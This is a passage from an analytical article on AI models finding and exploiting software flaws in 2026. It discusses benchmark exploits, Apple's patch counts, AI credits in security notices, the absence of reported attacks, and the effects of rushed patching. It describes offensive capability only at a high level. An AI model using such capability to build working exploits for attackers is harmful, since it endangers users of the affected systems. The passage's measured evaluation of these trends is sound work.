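*ExploitBench* had already produced a counterexample when Duong spoke. The reliable V8 exploit used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark, had privately discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that Mythos carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without any public information about the technique. The idea wasn't new, but the model could not have copied it from a published source, so "reproducing documented methods" is too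 narrow a description of that work.

Duong's view fits the later models less well. The Astra models found routes through Zero Energy that its designers had not planned, and GPT-6 Astra built a chain from new flaws without ideas from experts. These results show that a model no longer always needs experts to choose the approach, even against a target that its testers consider well defended. They don't prove that a model invented a general technique, because old methods can exploit new flaws and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its operating system test for outsiders to judge.

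Judgements of this kind also go out of date quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, that length would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 between Duong's interview and the Zero Energy results.

His claim that Mythos could not have built the Mac exploit alone is still untested. A direct test would give the model Calif's two flaws and an M5 Mac running macOS 26.4.1 with MIE on, provide no expert help, and repeat the run enough times to measure a success rate. Neither Calif nor Anthropic has published such a test.

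## Bug reports, patches and attacks on software in use

If models became as good at finding flaws during 2026 as the tests suggest, companies should have had more flaws to fix in everyday software. Apple's July updates, which closed the two flaws in Calif's exploit, seem to fit that expectation. Zero Day Initiative counted 210 distinct vulnerabilities fixed across all of Apple's systems, compared with 37 the month before, and wrote that Apple was "not immune to the bug apocalypse" affecting other companies. The Eclectic Light Company's *What has changed in macOS Tahoe 26.6?* (2026) reports a record 143 fixes for the Mac alone.

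### What a count of fixes measures

A flaw enters these counts when Apple releases the fix, which may be months after someone found it. Dang found Calif's two flaws in April, for example, but they count towards July. Apple can also move fixes from one month to another by changing its release schedule. According to Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5.2* (2026), the update of 29 June delivered fixes that had first appeared in the test version of macOS 26.6. If Apple had held them until the release of 26.6 itself, the same flaws would have produced a June count close to zero and an even higher July count.

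The totals also depend on what people choose to examine. Apple's notice for macOS 26.6 credits a researcher who uses the name stratan, alone or with others, for nine flaws, all in software that handles 3D graphics. It credits Peter Malone, one of the people who found the SMB flaw, alone or with others, for fifteen. The two share or hold credit for 24 of the notice's 155 CVE numbers, so a few determined reporters can raise a monthly total considerably, with or without AI.

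Counts also vary by source. SANS Internet Storm Center counted 187 vulnerabilities in the same July updates, partly because its list omits some CVE numbers that share an entry with others. Its *Apple Patches Everything* counted 84 in May 2026 and called that about average for such updates. Its *Apple Patches Everything* (2025) counted 145 in a single set of updates in March 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The July count was 29% above that earlier peak, a much smaller increase than the jump from 37 to 210.

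### The months after July

In August the total fell to 108 flaws, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches iOS and macOS*. Of these, 87 affected only iOS 18, an older iPhone system. Apple had already fixed many of them in its newer systems in July, so adding up the monthly totals counts those flaws twice.

*iOS Security Updates* (2026), a guide that volunteers compile from Apple's notices, lists older and newer systems separately. It covers iPhones and iPads rather than Macs, but all three share a kernel and much other code.

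| Date in 2026 | Newest iPhone system | Flaws Apple listed at first | After later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | iOS 26.5 | 67 | |
| 29 June | iOS 26.5.2 | 38 | |
| 27 July | iOS 26.6 | 86 | |
| 17 August | iOS 26.6.1 | 29 | |
| 14 September | iOS 27 | 126 | 163 |
| 26 October | iOS 27.2 | 163 | 172 |
| 9 November | iOS 27.2.1 | 9 | |

Apple listed more iPhone flaws in September than in July, and more again in October, so July was not an isolated peak. The first versions of its notices listed 191 flaws from May to July and 318 from August to October, a rise of about two thirds. September's figure is hard to interpret because it includes iOS 27, the year's major new version, and a year of development can bring many fixes at once. October had no such release, so its figure is better evidence that Apple really was fixing more flaws.

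Six months is a short period, and November's nine fixes came only two weeks after a very large update. The counts don't show what caused the rise. More people may have been looking for bugs, their tools may have improved, or Apple may have cleared a backlog before and after a major release.

### AI systems in the credits

The credits in Apple's notices are the most direct public record of AI's part in these fixes. I counted an entry in the macOS 26.6 notice if the credit for any of its flaws named an AI model or an AI-based bug-finding system. A company or team name didn't count, even if it contained "AI", as in "NVIDIA AI Red Team" or "Mooth.ai". I also left out the acknowledgments at the end of the notice, which aren't tied to particular CVE numbers.

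By this rule, 10 of the 143 entries name an AI system, or about 7%.

| AI system | Entries that name it | Entries with no other finder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 2 |
| XGPT | 3 | 0 |
| Xint Code | 2 | 2 |
| Atuin | 1 | 0 |
| GLM | 1 | 0 |

These figures come from the 28 July version of the notice. By 4 September Apple had removed two entries, neither of which named an AI system, so the share barely changed.

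The count may be too low because finders don't have to mention the tools they used. The notice credits Calif for ten flaws, but only two of those credits name Claude. Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* says the security firm Bynario found the Screen Sharing flaw it reported with an automated process built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Bynario's part of the credit names only a person, Alfredo Pesoli. The count includes this flaw only because another finder credited Atuin. None of the credits identifies anyone as working for Apple, which had access to Mythos Preview, so the notice probably leaves out flaws that Apple's staff found with the model.

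The count can also be too high as a measure of what AI added. In six of the ten entries, Apple also credits finders who named no AI system. XGPT, for instance, is listed alongside nine other credits for one kernel flaw, so Apple would almost certainly have heard about that flaw anyway. A credit also doesn't show how much the system did. The system may have found the flaw alone, or a person may have found it and used the system to check the result.

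The true share of flaws found with AI is probably well above 7%, since people can easily leave out that they used an AI tool, and few have a reason to claim it falsely. The share that Apple would have missed without AI could be much smaller.

### Calif's other reports

Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple by July, but it didn't say how many Apple had accepted, how many duplicated someone else's report or how many involved AI. Calif shares credit with other people for seven of its ten flaws in the macOS 26.6 notice, which gives some idea of the overlap. The three credited to Calif alone include the WebDAV leak in its exploit.

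In August, Calif rebuilt two remote attacks on Screen Sharing from fixes that Apple had released on 27 July and 6 August. This work added no new flaws to the total. Pesoli had reported one of the underlying flaws. A researcher known as osxreverser had found the other but never told Apple, which fixed it in macOS 26.6 without giving it a CVE number. One of the most serious flaws that Apple fixed in July is therefore missing from every count of that month's vulnerabilities.

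### No reported attacks

Nobody is publicly known to have used either of the exploit's two flaws in a real attack. Apple usually adds a remark to a flaw's entry in its security notices when it learns of such an attack. It did so in September for a flaw that someone may have used against specific people. That flaw was in CoreGraphics, the software that draws images and documents. As of 4 September, the macOS 26.6 notice had no such remark about the SMB or WebDAV flaw.

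CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also does not list the SMB flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Calif's chain needs that flaw, so CISA has not listed an attack with the whole chain either. Press coverage of the exploit describes Calif's demonstration and mentions no victims.

These sources can reveal attacks on Macs quickly. For example, Apple released an emergency update for a Screen Sharing flaw on 6 August. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* reported that the Dutch national cybersecurity agency first warned of the flaw the next day and revised its warning on 12 August, after attacks had begun. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers gained root access and installed software to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 18 August and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to Tanium's *Critical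 macOS Screen Sharing Authentication Bypass* (2026).

That attack was unusually easy to notice because it reached Macs directly over the internet and left a program running on them. By osxreverser's count, about 40,000 Macs had Screen Sharing exposed to the internet. A privilege escalation is harder to notice because it comes later in a break-in, and investigators who find spyware on a Mac may never learn how it got root. A reliable exploit also causes no crash to investigate. Until 27 July, hardly anyone outside Apple and Calif would have known what to look for.

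Apple's remarks are not a complete record either. In November, Apple fixed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, 13 days after CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Apple's notice mentioned no attack. The company may have had no evidence of one on its own devices, since the CISA entry covers Brotli in general, but it and CISA clearly use different standards.

Viktor Bulanek, who runs a security testing company, pointed out in Moonlock's *Latest update patches a critical flaw in macOS Screen Sharing* that attackers can exploit a flaw without anyone reporting it. He was discussing the Screen Sharing flaws, one of which attackers did use. For Calif's two flaws, the lack of reported attacks makes a large, careless campaign unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a few careful attacks, particularly as several people had found the SMB flaw independently.

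### Incident or hazard

The OECD's AI incident monitor nevertheless lists the case as an "AI Incident" rather than a potential hazard. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that Mythos had helped create a working exploit that compromised Apple's protection.

In the OECD's terms, an incident leads to actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. Calif's demonstration had no known victim. The best argument for calling it an incident is that it defeated a security protection, so it was more than a theoretical warning. The entry also refers to "realized harm potential", which confuses the two categories. Potential for harm defines a hazard, and showing that the potential exists doesn't turn it into actual harm.

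Another part of the reasoning is that Apple's hardware security is critical infrastructure and that the exploit disrupted it. No service stopped working because of the demonstration.

"Incident" would be the better label only if an attack using the exploit were confirmed. The label matters to anyone who uses the database to measure harm from AI, because a rise in "incidents" could partly reflect more researchers finding and responsibly reporting flaws.

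### Earlier fixes and a heavier load

Responsible reports like this are the main benefit that AI offers defenders. The two flaws Calif found were in software that people were already using, and Apple fixed them before any known attack used them. Each fix also stops anyone who had found the same flaw and kept it secret from using it. This benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that a fix prevented.

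Apple lists 19 separate credits for one memory flaw in the macOS 26.6 kernel and 18 for another. Some of the finders may have worked together, but Apple's staff still had to read many reports, reproduce the problem and work out that they described the same mistake. The number of fixes therefore understates the work, and Apple doesn't publish how many reports it receives or rejects.

In August, MacRumors' *iOS 26.6.1 and macOS Tahoe 26.6.2 Fix Nearly 30 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that Apple had released three security updates in three weeks, and attributed this to AI bringing bugs to light "faster than the company's typical release schedule can absorb". That may be right, but the updates also had other causes. One update was the emergency fix for Screen Sharing. Another, according to TidBITS's *Apple Backpatches Beta Security Fixes into macOS 26.6.2* (2026), gave current and older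 systems fixes that Apple had already made in test versions of its next systems. Apple had also announced in June that it might occasionally release updates containing only security fixes.

More frequent updates shorten the time between a discovery and its fix, but attackers can also study each update to find the flaws it fixes. After its quick work on Screen Sharing, Calif concluded that the gap between a patch and a usable attack "is collapsing". This makes it riskier to fix newer systems before older ones. In July Apple fixed a flaw in its video encoding software that could let an app run its own code with the kernel's privileges. Zero Day Initiative considered the flaw one of the most serious in the release. iPhones on iOS 18 got the fix 21 days later. The delay for the CoreGraphics fix was 28 days, although Apple already knew that someone might have used that flaw in an attack.

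Organisations with many computers face a similar choice. They can install an update at once and risk breaking something, or test it first and stay exposed longer. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, linked this pressure to a series of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

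The evidence covers only the NSA outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The NSA case shows that rushed patching can do damage, but one outage isn't enough to show how often this happens or whether slower patching would have been safer.

### What Mac owners needed to do

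Mac owners needed macOS 26.6, Sequoia 15.7.8 or Sonoma 14.8.8 to fix both flaws that Calif's exploit used. Macs running earlier releases of those three systems were vulnerable whether or not they had an M5 chip, although Calif demonstrated its exploit only on an M5.

The risk depended on who could run programs on the Mac, so it was highest on machines that many people share, such as those in schools and offices. On a Mac with one owner, an attacker would first have needed to get a malicious program running, and that program could already have read many of the owner's documents without root access.

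Neither Apple's notice nor Calif's July post gives owners a way to check whether someone used the flaws on their Mac before the update. No attacks had been reported, so most owners had no reason to do more than install the update.

Tahoe users had a reason to update past 26.6, which still contained the Screen Sharing flaw that attackers went on to use in August. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) lists the fix for that flaw as the only one in the emergency update. Sequoia users needed 15.7.9 and Sonoma users 14.8.9. Calif also advised people to turn Screen Sharing off or, if they needed it, to restrict access to it with a firewall rule or a private network connection.
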